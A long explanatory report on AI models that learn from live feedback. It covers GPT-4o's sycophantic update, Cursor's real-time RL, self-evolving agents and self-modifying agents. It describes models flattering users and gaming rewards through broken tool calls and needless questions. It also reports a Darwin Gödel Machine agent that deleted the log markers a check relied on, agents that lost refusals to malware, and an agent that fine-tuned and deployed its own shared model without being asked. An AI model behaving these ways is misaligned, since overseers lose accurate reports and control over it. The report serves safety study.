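### How user ratings entered GPT-4o's training

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT in early 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated it.

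The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers, each answer received scores from several reward signals, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals included whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The result depended heavily on how much weight each signal had.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with changes to its use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model became noticeably more sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

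Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each answer as

score = (1 − w) · P + w · U

where P is the primary signal's rating, U is the users' rating and w is the weight on users. A candid answer gets P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, and a flattering one gets P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. If two separate changes each add 0.2 to w, either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Tests of each change by itself would therefore find nothing wrong. The FDA asks medical manufacturers to assess planned changes in combination for the same reason.

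OpenAI did test the combined model, but it had no test for sycophancy among the checks that decided a release.

### What each check showed

The company describes four main kinds of check. The most capable models also get tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a red-team review.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
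| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. The testers had misgivings about the update, but results everywhere else were good. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

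The New York Times reported a version of events less favourable to OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which appears to reprint that investigation, says that OpenAI created many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred one called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

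OpenAI, however, says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's account implies that the expert check worked and managers overruled it, while OpenAI's implies that the experts noticed a problem but did not identify it. In both accounts, experts had doubts, but favourable user data outweighed them. OpenAI's process apparently did not let these doubts block a release, so the outcome depended on how managers weighed the experts' impressions against the user data.

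The A/B test was also not fully independent of training, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the training signal and the test measured them too. A model that training had made more agreeable would naturally score well on them. The test used new users, which guards against chance results but doesn't correct a measure that rewards the wrong behaviour. Return visits have a similar weakness, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them.

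Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose flattery seriously harmed one user in 10,000. An A/B test with 50,000 users would include about five such users, too few to affect the overall ratings, and some of them might have given a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the same rate would harm 50,000 people.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff then watched usage data, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

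Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly without changing the weights. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The full release therefore lasted about four days, with some mitigation for the last day or two.

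OpenAI could roll back the update because it had kept the earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Restoring a checkpoint does not by itself delete memories the system saved about users after the update. Those memories could matter because OpenAI had seen some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

People probably noticed the change partly because it was abrupt. If OpenAI had spread the same shift over fifty small updates, each might have looked like ordinary variation.

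### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage flattery, and let more users test models before release. It also planned to offer a choice of default personalities.

The second account, from 2 May, focused on the release process. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests, and it promised to give hands-on testing more weight, announce small updates and explain their known limitations. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before other users.

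Outsiders can check only some of these promises. Anyone can read the release notes to see whether they now list limitations. OpenAI could publish sycophancy scores to show that it runs the tests, but this would not show that a bad score stops a release. The most important promise concerns decisions inside the company, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce each update it withholds, so it is unclear how far the company has kept that promise. The two accounts set no deadlines and no numerical limit on sycophancy, so a later release with some flattery would not clearly break it.

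### Why Cursor releases new versions so often

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first trained on live feedback with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

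0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%, and training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

The training method needs fresh data. It changes the weights in the direction given by

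average of (reward × ∇ log π(a | s))

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's suggestion, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes this suggestion. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A suggestion with a positive reward becomes more likely, and one with a negative reward less likely. But the average has to cover suggestions from the model that is being updated. After one update, the old data describe a slightly different model, so Cursor has to put the new one in front of users before it can take the next step properly. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting new data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

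Frequent releases are therefore part of the training method. A month-long review of an ordinary frozen model only delays its release, but with this method the training data also get older during the review.

### From user responses to a new checkpoint

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a much larger model that works as a coding agent. It can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. The company calls the method "real-time RL", short for reinforcement learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the following cycle:

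1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates from these rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
3. It runs the new checkpoint through evaluation suites to look for significant regressions, meaning tasks on which the model has become worse.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint to users and the cycle starts again.

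The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor does not use bounded adaptation here and relies on the third step to reject bad results.

Cursor has disclosed only part of Composer's reward. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. Part of the reward also comes from the model's edits. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Cursor also uses explicit ratings and comments to identify weaknesses and design new tests and training problems.

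Live training comes after a longer stage in simulated coding environments. There the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows more precisely which were better than usual. A real user's request produces only one attempt. If it fails, it wastes the user's time as well as computing time, so the model has to be good before live training begins. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, says in the same interview that live updates are in effect A/B tests on users.

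For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported three A/B results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users, the length of the test, the margin of error, or whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. All three changes look like improvements, but the first two are close to what the training presumably rewarded. As with GPT-4o, they are stronger evidence that the training achieved its target than that the target was right.

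### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal in a way that defeats the signal's purpose.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

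Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1. If the model has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An example with a broken call was discarded and had no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so a broken call is the better option. Cursor intentionally gave Tab a reward of 0 for showing nothing, since an editor should sometimes leave the programmer alone. Composer's training accidentally created a similar way to avoid a negative reward. Cursor calls the broken calls deliberate, but training could produce them without any plan by the model, by making unpenalised behaviour more common.

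Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also carries a penalty of 1 in the example above, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Cursor does not explain how it found the problem.

In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise all of them. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply, because a quirk in the reward meant that asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

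The measure of how many edits stay in the codebase might not have revealed this. Suppose users make 100 requests, of which 80 are easy and 20 are risky. If 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones stay, 82 edits survive, a rate of 82%. If the model instead asks a question in each risky case and the user gives up, only 72 edits survive, but the rate rises to 90%. This example assumes the rate is calculated per edit, which Cursor does not specify. The problem was visible in the number of edits per request.

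The two fixes also changed Cursor's learning procedure. An assessor who had approved the original procedure would have needed to review it again after each new reward function, even if the tests and the release rule had stayed the same.

### How much time is left for people to review an update?

At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release at most 4.8 a day, about 34 a week or 1,750 a year. The company does not report its average. Its May 2026 announcement of a later model, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, does not mention real-time RL, so it is unclear whether the live updates have continued at this pace.

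The GPT-4o case gives a rough idea of how long a human safety review takes, though there is no standard length. OpenAI watched the released model for two days before it was sure that something was wrong. Cursor could release nine or ten checkpoints in that time. About five days passed between the start of OpenAI's release and the end of its rollback, enough time for 24 checkpoints. At that rate, users would be several versions ahead by the time a team understood a problem in one version.

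If each checkpoint took one expert a working day to review, about seven full-time reviewers could cover 34 a week. The delay is harder to avoid. Adding an eight-hour review to every cycle would lengthen the cycle from five hours to 13 and cut the maximum from 4.8 checkpoints a day to about 1.8. Training could continue during the review, but it would use data from an older model. Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes training more difficult and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

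Cursor could instead rely on automatic tests for most checkpoints and have people examine one each week, or about one in 34. This might be enough if the automatic tests reliably stopped large changes and someone tracked how small losses added up over many approvals.

A fast pipeline also lets Cursor correct a fault it understands with the next checkpoint, perhaps within hours. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the update cycle as tasks become longer, which would leave more time for review. Users currently give feedback within about an hour of a suggested edit, but an agent that works alone for half a day can't get feedback on the result until it has finished.

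Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a hundred customers each had their own version, updated at the current maximum pace, those versions would need up to 480 assessments a day. Each customer would probably produce too little data for such frequent updates, but a central team would still have many more versions to compare.

### What Cursor's account leaves out

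The post mentions no safety tests. The evaluation suite it names, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. Jain (2026) says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the suite measures correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists additional tests for ambiguous requests, following instructions, editing when the user only asked a question, code quality and responses to interruptions. None of these tests checks whether the model writes malware on request, runs destructive commands or introduces security flaws. Cursor may run such tests without publishing them.

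They would be useful because Composer closely resembles CodeBot, the Oxford essay's imaginary assistant whose refusals weakened. When Composer refuses a harmful request, the user may well send a dissatisfied follow-up, which could count against the refusal in training. There is no public evidence that Composer's refusals have weakened in this way.

It is also unclear whether Cursor checks for regressions against the previous checkpoint or against a fixed reference, which would guard against slow decline. A fixed reference would take some effort to maintain. Jain notes that Cursor refreshes its suite every few months and that scores are comparable only within the same version, so to measure a year of change, Cursor would have to keep the old checkpoint and run it on the new tasks.

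The post also does not describe rollback, or any other response to a problem that appears after a checkpoint with good results goes to users. Cursor probably keeps earlier checkpoints, and loading one could be quick, but someone still has to decide which one. If a fault developed gradually over 20 checkpoints, the previous checkpoint would have almost all of it, and the one before the fault began might lack many useful improvements.

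The offline tests may also be limited because, according to Cassano, models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there. Cursor tries to make its evaluations more realistic by running them with a fixed copy of the software that real users have. This should help, although a task can still look artificial in other ways.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit every part of the system that turns behaviour into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it produces a better model by definition.

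The last point is true, but it rests on an assumption that Cursor needs to establish. GPT-4o shows that users can approve of the behaviour that is causing the problem. People in the A/B test liked the model and, according to the newspaper, came back more often. Their approval helped the flattering version pass the final check. After the full release, user feedback did help OpenAI recognise the problem, and the company thanked people for speaking up. But staff had to be willing to interpret users' comments. More training on thumbs-up ratings could have made the flattery worse.

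Cursor's own examples offer only limited support for the argument. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the system discarded the examples containing them, so their dissatisfaction did not affect the reward. The reward also did not penalize needless questions. Cursor discovered that problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and it does not say that complaints led it to either problem.

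Developers can sometimes detect cheating in simulation too, because they can inspect how a model reached its answer there as well as in live use. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor used automated monitoring tools that exposed two shortcuts. The model had recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache, and it had decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

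The argument is stronger for coding than for conversation. A programmer can run the code, and colleagues may review it, so an edit that stays in the project has usually passed some test besides the user's first impression. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job has no comparable way to check the answer.

Code can satisfy its user and still be unsafe. A login page with a hidden security flaw may work without visible problems for months, so the edit that created it would count as a success. If the secure version needs more code and causes more initial errors, training on user responses could even favour the flawed one. To detect this, Cursor would need a measure that doesn't depend on users noticing the flaw, such as a security scan of the edits they keep.

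## Agents that learn from their own experience

Cursor's engineers choose the reward and run tests before a new version of Composer reaches users. Some experimental agents change themselves without either step. They write notes on what worked, save code for later use or train on problems they invent, and the changes take effect immediately. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for cases where such changes cause unintended harm, even without an attacker. In a 2025 study, they looked for it in all four parts of an agent that can change: the model, memory, tools and workflow.

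### Models that invent their own exercises

In a training method called Absolute-Zero, one model makes up coding problems and tries to solve them, while a Python program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues took four Qwen2.5 models trained this way and compared them with the originals on harmful requests. They used two benchmarks for all the models, HarmBench, which has 400 requests, and SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000. They gave only the two coding models a third benchmark, RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malware.

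| Model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell, though only modestly on general requests. The coding models almost stopped refusing to write malware, perhaps because the training had rewarded them for producing working code whatever the problem. Two of the four models started as base models, which have not been through the usual safety training, so they had less safe behavior to lose than a commercial chatbot.

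The researchers also ran the training themselves on two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually in both. The published trend is a smoothed curve, which would hide small jumps.

Another agent, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. In 140 risky situations, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. On phishing websites, one of ten categories with only a handful of cases each, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The study attributes this to a loss of risk awareness, but its phishing example suggests that greater skill was the cause. The original agent clicked on the text box of a fake chatbot page and got stuck, while the trained agent carried on and pressed the dangerous button. In a different example, the original agent refused to add a horrific picture to a video to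 frighten viewers, and the trained agent complied. An assessor should record refusals separately from failures to complete the task, because an agent that is safe only through lack of skill will become unsafe as it improves.

### Coding notes that weakened refusals

The main memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion weights. The agent worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then gave it the 160 malware requests, with and without these summaries. With the summaries, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of answers were neither.

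The weights were the same in both tests, but the notes had changed the model's input. A model with an empty memory can therefore pass a safety test, and pass it again a year later, while the agent built on it fails.

The SE-Agent comparison does not isolate the effect of what the notes contained. Without notes, the prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. With notes, the prompt was much longer and also encouraged the model to use its memories to complete the task. The added length or the encouragement could have reduced refusals on its own.

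*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, from a different group, tested agents on harmful web browser tasks after they had gathered experience only from harmless ones. To control for length, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful tasks.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
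|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The memories therefore had an effect that length alone doesn't explain, although it was smaller than in the malware test. The agents also became less safe in simulated household tasks. In the cases that changed from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that most of the retrieved memories described how to carry out a task, which encouraged the agent to act. In some cases, the memory had only fixed a formatting error that used to stop the agent from completing anything. These made up 38.9% of Claude's changed cases in the household tests, so part of the measured loss of safety again came from the agent becoming more capable.

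Storing refusals as well as successes limited the damage, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks. Similarly, Mistral refused more harmless requests when its fine-tuning data included refusals.

### How one rewarded refund changed a service agent

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from users' ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures for the agent to consult. In one case, the records showed that users hated advice to visit an emergency room (a 1% success rate) and loved reassurance (99%). A user then reported a gunshot wound to the chest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses followed the ratings against the interests of the user or the company, compared with none when the models had no memory.

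These cases show that agents will follow heavily skewed records, but not how often ordinary use would produce such records. The prompts also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, which encouraged the same behavior.

In a customer service simulation, the agent's memory started empty and built up over 100 rounds. The agent was Qwen2.5-72B, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

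This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one model and what appears to be a single simulation. Rerunning the simulation without that refund would test the explanation. It is also hard to check how the simulated customer gave ratings, because the paper's rating prompt is for a different scenario, in which a customer rewards a salesperson for lying about a drone.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that ratings matter. It tested nine models on 108 sets of three related questions, on topics such as health and finance, and gave them a mixture of correct and misleading memories. Each answer went into the memory before the next question. Without ratings, the average share of unsafe answers stayed roughly level over the three rounds, at 76.2%, 77.5% and 75.2%. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, it rose from 76.2% to 84.2%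 and then 85.5%.

Their tool-using tasks gave a different result. Over three rounds, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour rose about as much without memory (from 78.3% to 89.2%) as with it (from 77.1% to 89.2%), so the later tasks were probably just harder. A second model showed the same pattern. To show that experience has made an agent less safe, a tester therefore also needs to run the later tasks on a copy that has no experience.

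### Different checks for gradual and sudden loss

If the smaller base model's 4.5-point loss on HarmBench had built up evenly over 20 checks, each version checked would have given about one more unsafe answer in 400 than the version before it, and the last would have given 18 more than the original. Detecting this decline requires a large test and, as with bio-creep, a fixed baseline. The exact timing of the checks matters little because the model at step 110 behaves much like the model at step 100.

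Ten queries were enough to reveal the service agent's collapse, and a comparison with the previous check would also have revealed it. But the earlier results gave no warning, so the problem is detecting a collapse soon enough. If an agent serves 500 customers a day and testers examine it every Monday morning, a bad memory saved that afternoon could affect nearly 3,500 people before the next test.

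More frequent tests would shorten this period. Developers could instead hold back new memories until the agent has passed a test with them, as in a staged update pipeline. The deployment checklist by Shao and colleagues recommends testing modified components before they go live, keeping a permanent log of changes, and having a tested way to return to an earlier state. The test has to include requests that cause the agent to retrieve the new memory. If the memory is a note on refunds, for example, testing the agent only with malware requests would not show how the note affects its behavior.

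The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that any fixed threshold for rejecting suspicious memories becomes unreliable as the contents of the memory shift, because the agent's own behaviour makes harmful entries look normal.

A system that learns continuously needs both a long-term comparison and a quick response to sudden changes. An assessor can't choose a check just from which part of the system changes. In *On Safety Risks*, agents with memory became less safe within the first steps and then mostly levelled off, with some further decline in safety beyond 800 steps. The sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o came from a single update to the weights.

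### Tools that were safe for their first task

To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an ordinary archive, and the agent could write and save a tool for this. The second archive contained a file whose name pointed outside the chosen folder, to the system's password file. The saved tool used the file names without checking them, so unpacking the second archive with it could overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer.

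Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The paper's summary gives only the worst result, 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of the second tasks, the saved tool itself had a security flaw. In another 31.0%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by skipping a necessary check. Reviewing each new tool before the agent saves it could prevent the first kind of failure but not the second.

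In one example, an agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical, which was what the user wanted. The agent later chose the same tool to update a single settings file on a live system, where it would also have deleted all the other settings files. Someone who reviewed the tool after the first task would have found nothing wrong with it.

The experiment does not show how much the saved tools added to the risk, because it did not include agents that had to write new code for the second task. Those agents might have made many of the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight models tested, also judged the results, and it had the lowest unsafe rate, at 56%.

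Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. In one test, researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools, with 371 cases in all. The models refused about 3% of the time on average, and the best, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the time. However, the researchers had instructed the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers asked for a safety check first, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models could evidently recognise much of the malicious code when told to look for it, but they still accepted it in almost a third of cases.

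### Three attempts instead of one

In the workflow experiment, the researchers used AFlow to search for a better way of solving ordinary programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B. The search started with a workflow that asked the model for one answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow asked for three answers separately and had the model choose among them. The refusal rate on the 160 malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

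Nothing in the new workflow mentions safety or looks dangerous. But if the selection step prefers any code to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. With independent attempts, the chance of this is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the close match may be partly luck. The selection step can also make an answer more harmful. Asked for a program to send spam from hijacked computers, the model produced two versions that only pretended to contact a control server and one that really did, and it selected the third as the most complete.

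A developer would miss this effect by testing the model alone or by reading the workflow without running it on harmful requests. The original agent refused only slightly more than a third of the malware requests, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model with strong refusals. By the same calculation, a model that refused 99% of the time would refuse all three attempts 97% of the time.

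### How much the fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training. They told agents with memory to treat their memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they told the model to consider safety when choosing among the three answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Loss recovered |
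|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base model, through self-training | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| SE-Agent's memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Hand-written memories | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| AFlow's workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The safety training recovered most of a small loss. The added instructions required almost no resources but recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses. The researchers also proposed scanning new tools for flaws and checking them again at each reuse, but did not test this.

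Letting the agent correct its own memory seems to work better than giving it safety instructions. In the third round of Xie and colleagues' questions, with users who rewarded shortcuts, 85.5% of answers were unsafe without protection. Safety instructions lowered this to 69.6%, and a tool for rewriting misleading memories lowered it to about 50%. The agents with this tool could also search the web for facts, so correcting memories may not explain all of the improvement.

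In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a follow-up from the laboratory behind the misevolution study, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) evaluated newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that unsafe reuse of tools and the pursuit of high ratings persist, and that safety reminders provide "only superficial protection". They also found that agents may not become less safe when they interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

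When an agent changes only its memory, the frozen model could provide another safeguard. Qwen3-Coder still refused 99.4% of the malware requests when it was given them without notes. A developer could therefore show the model each request without memories first, stop if it refuses, and load the memories only if it agrees to help. This would take an extra model call for each request, and it would not catch a harmful step that arises partway through a task that looks innocent. It would also do little for the service agent, because a company should answer the kinds of requests its customers made, even if it should not always give a refund.

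## Agents that rewrite their own code or weights

In the update equation θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), developers normally write f and decide how to calculate the feedback r. An agent that modifies itself takes over part of this work by choosing what to change in its own code or weights. If it can also change the software that applies or scores updates, an assessor who approved the learning procedure can't assume the procedure will stay the same. A better test score may mean that the agent has improved, or that it has changed something the test depends on.

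### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own Python code. The language model inside it stays frozen, so the changes affect only its tools, prompts and workflow. The first version had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks an existing agent as the parent, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
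2. The parent examines logs of its own performance on coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more, up to 200 on one of the two benchmarks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

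After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first version. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to view files by line, to replace individual pieces of text instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

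When the best of many agents is picked by test score, that score tends to overstate its ability. If 80 agents could each solve 40% of all tasks, and each took an independent test of 50 tasks, the highest score would average about 57%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Much of the improvement was still real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first version's score, without having trained on that benchmark.

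The archive helped because progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that rejected every version that scored below its parent would have blocked the path to that agent. In a sandbox, where no users depend on the intermediate versions, it makes more sense to apply approval rules only to an agent that someone wants to release.

Both benchmarks measure coding ability, so they would not show whether the new workflow had weakened refusals. A similar workflow that AFlow found did weaken them.

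### Removing the evidence that a check relied on

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the code changes, kept the full ancestry of each agent, and did not use the agents for real software development. The agents couldn't change how the system selected parents or maintained the archive.

These precautions did not stop one agent from defeating a check. Some agents had claimed to use tools that they had not run, and the researchers set up a separate experiment to reduce this. Their check relied on special markers in the agent's logs. The agent removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and got a perfect score because the check could no longer detect invented tool use.

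This was reward hacking, like Composer's broken tool calls, but Composer exploited an existing gap in its reward, while the self-modifying agent created one by changing its own code. It did not need to edit the check because it controlled the logs that the check read. It would be safer for the sandbox to record tool use outside the agent's code. The paper's ethics statement leaves the boundary unclear, since it describes the permitted scope as the agent's "own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses".

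The researchers could see from the record of code changes how the agent had earned its score. The sandbox could not help here, because it limits what an agent does to other systems and does not affect whether the agent's results are honest.

In some other self-modifying systems, an assessor can hold even less fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure that produces modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

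### Schmidhuber's proof requirement

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, would accept only changes that it could prove beneficial. As *Gödel Machines* explains, the machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code and its goal. It also needs whatever is known about its environment. A part of the program called the proof searcher then looks for a rewrite for which it can prove

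expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

where utility measures how well the machine achieves its goal. The condition compares the rewrite with all the alternatives that further searching might find, as well as with the current program. Schmidhuber's later account in *2006* (2007) adds that a rewrite may even remove the proof searcher. The test is therefore open to modification here too, but the machine must first prove that removing it would be beneficial.

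Proving in advance that a change will help has not been practical because nobody can write down axioms that predict how most changes to a modern AI system will turn out. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need an accurate description of the model's behaviour on tasks it has not yet received. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with benchmark results, which are much easier to get but cover only the tasks in the benchmark. A proof, like a Seldonian guarantee, would protect only what someone had specified, in this case in the utility function.

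### A repair that replaced the shared model

Zhang and colleagues told their agents to modify themselves. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, examined whether an agent would do so during ordinary maintenance. One model with downloadable weights powered both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented, and at first it got every held-out query wrong.

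Irregular told an agent that users were receiving wrong answers and added, "Make sure it handles them," according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. The agent could edit the application, train the model and deploy a new version, but nobody asked it to do any training. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application and future instances of the agent then ran on that version.

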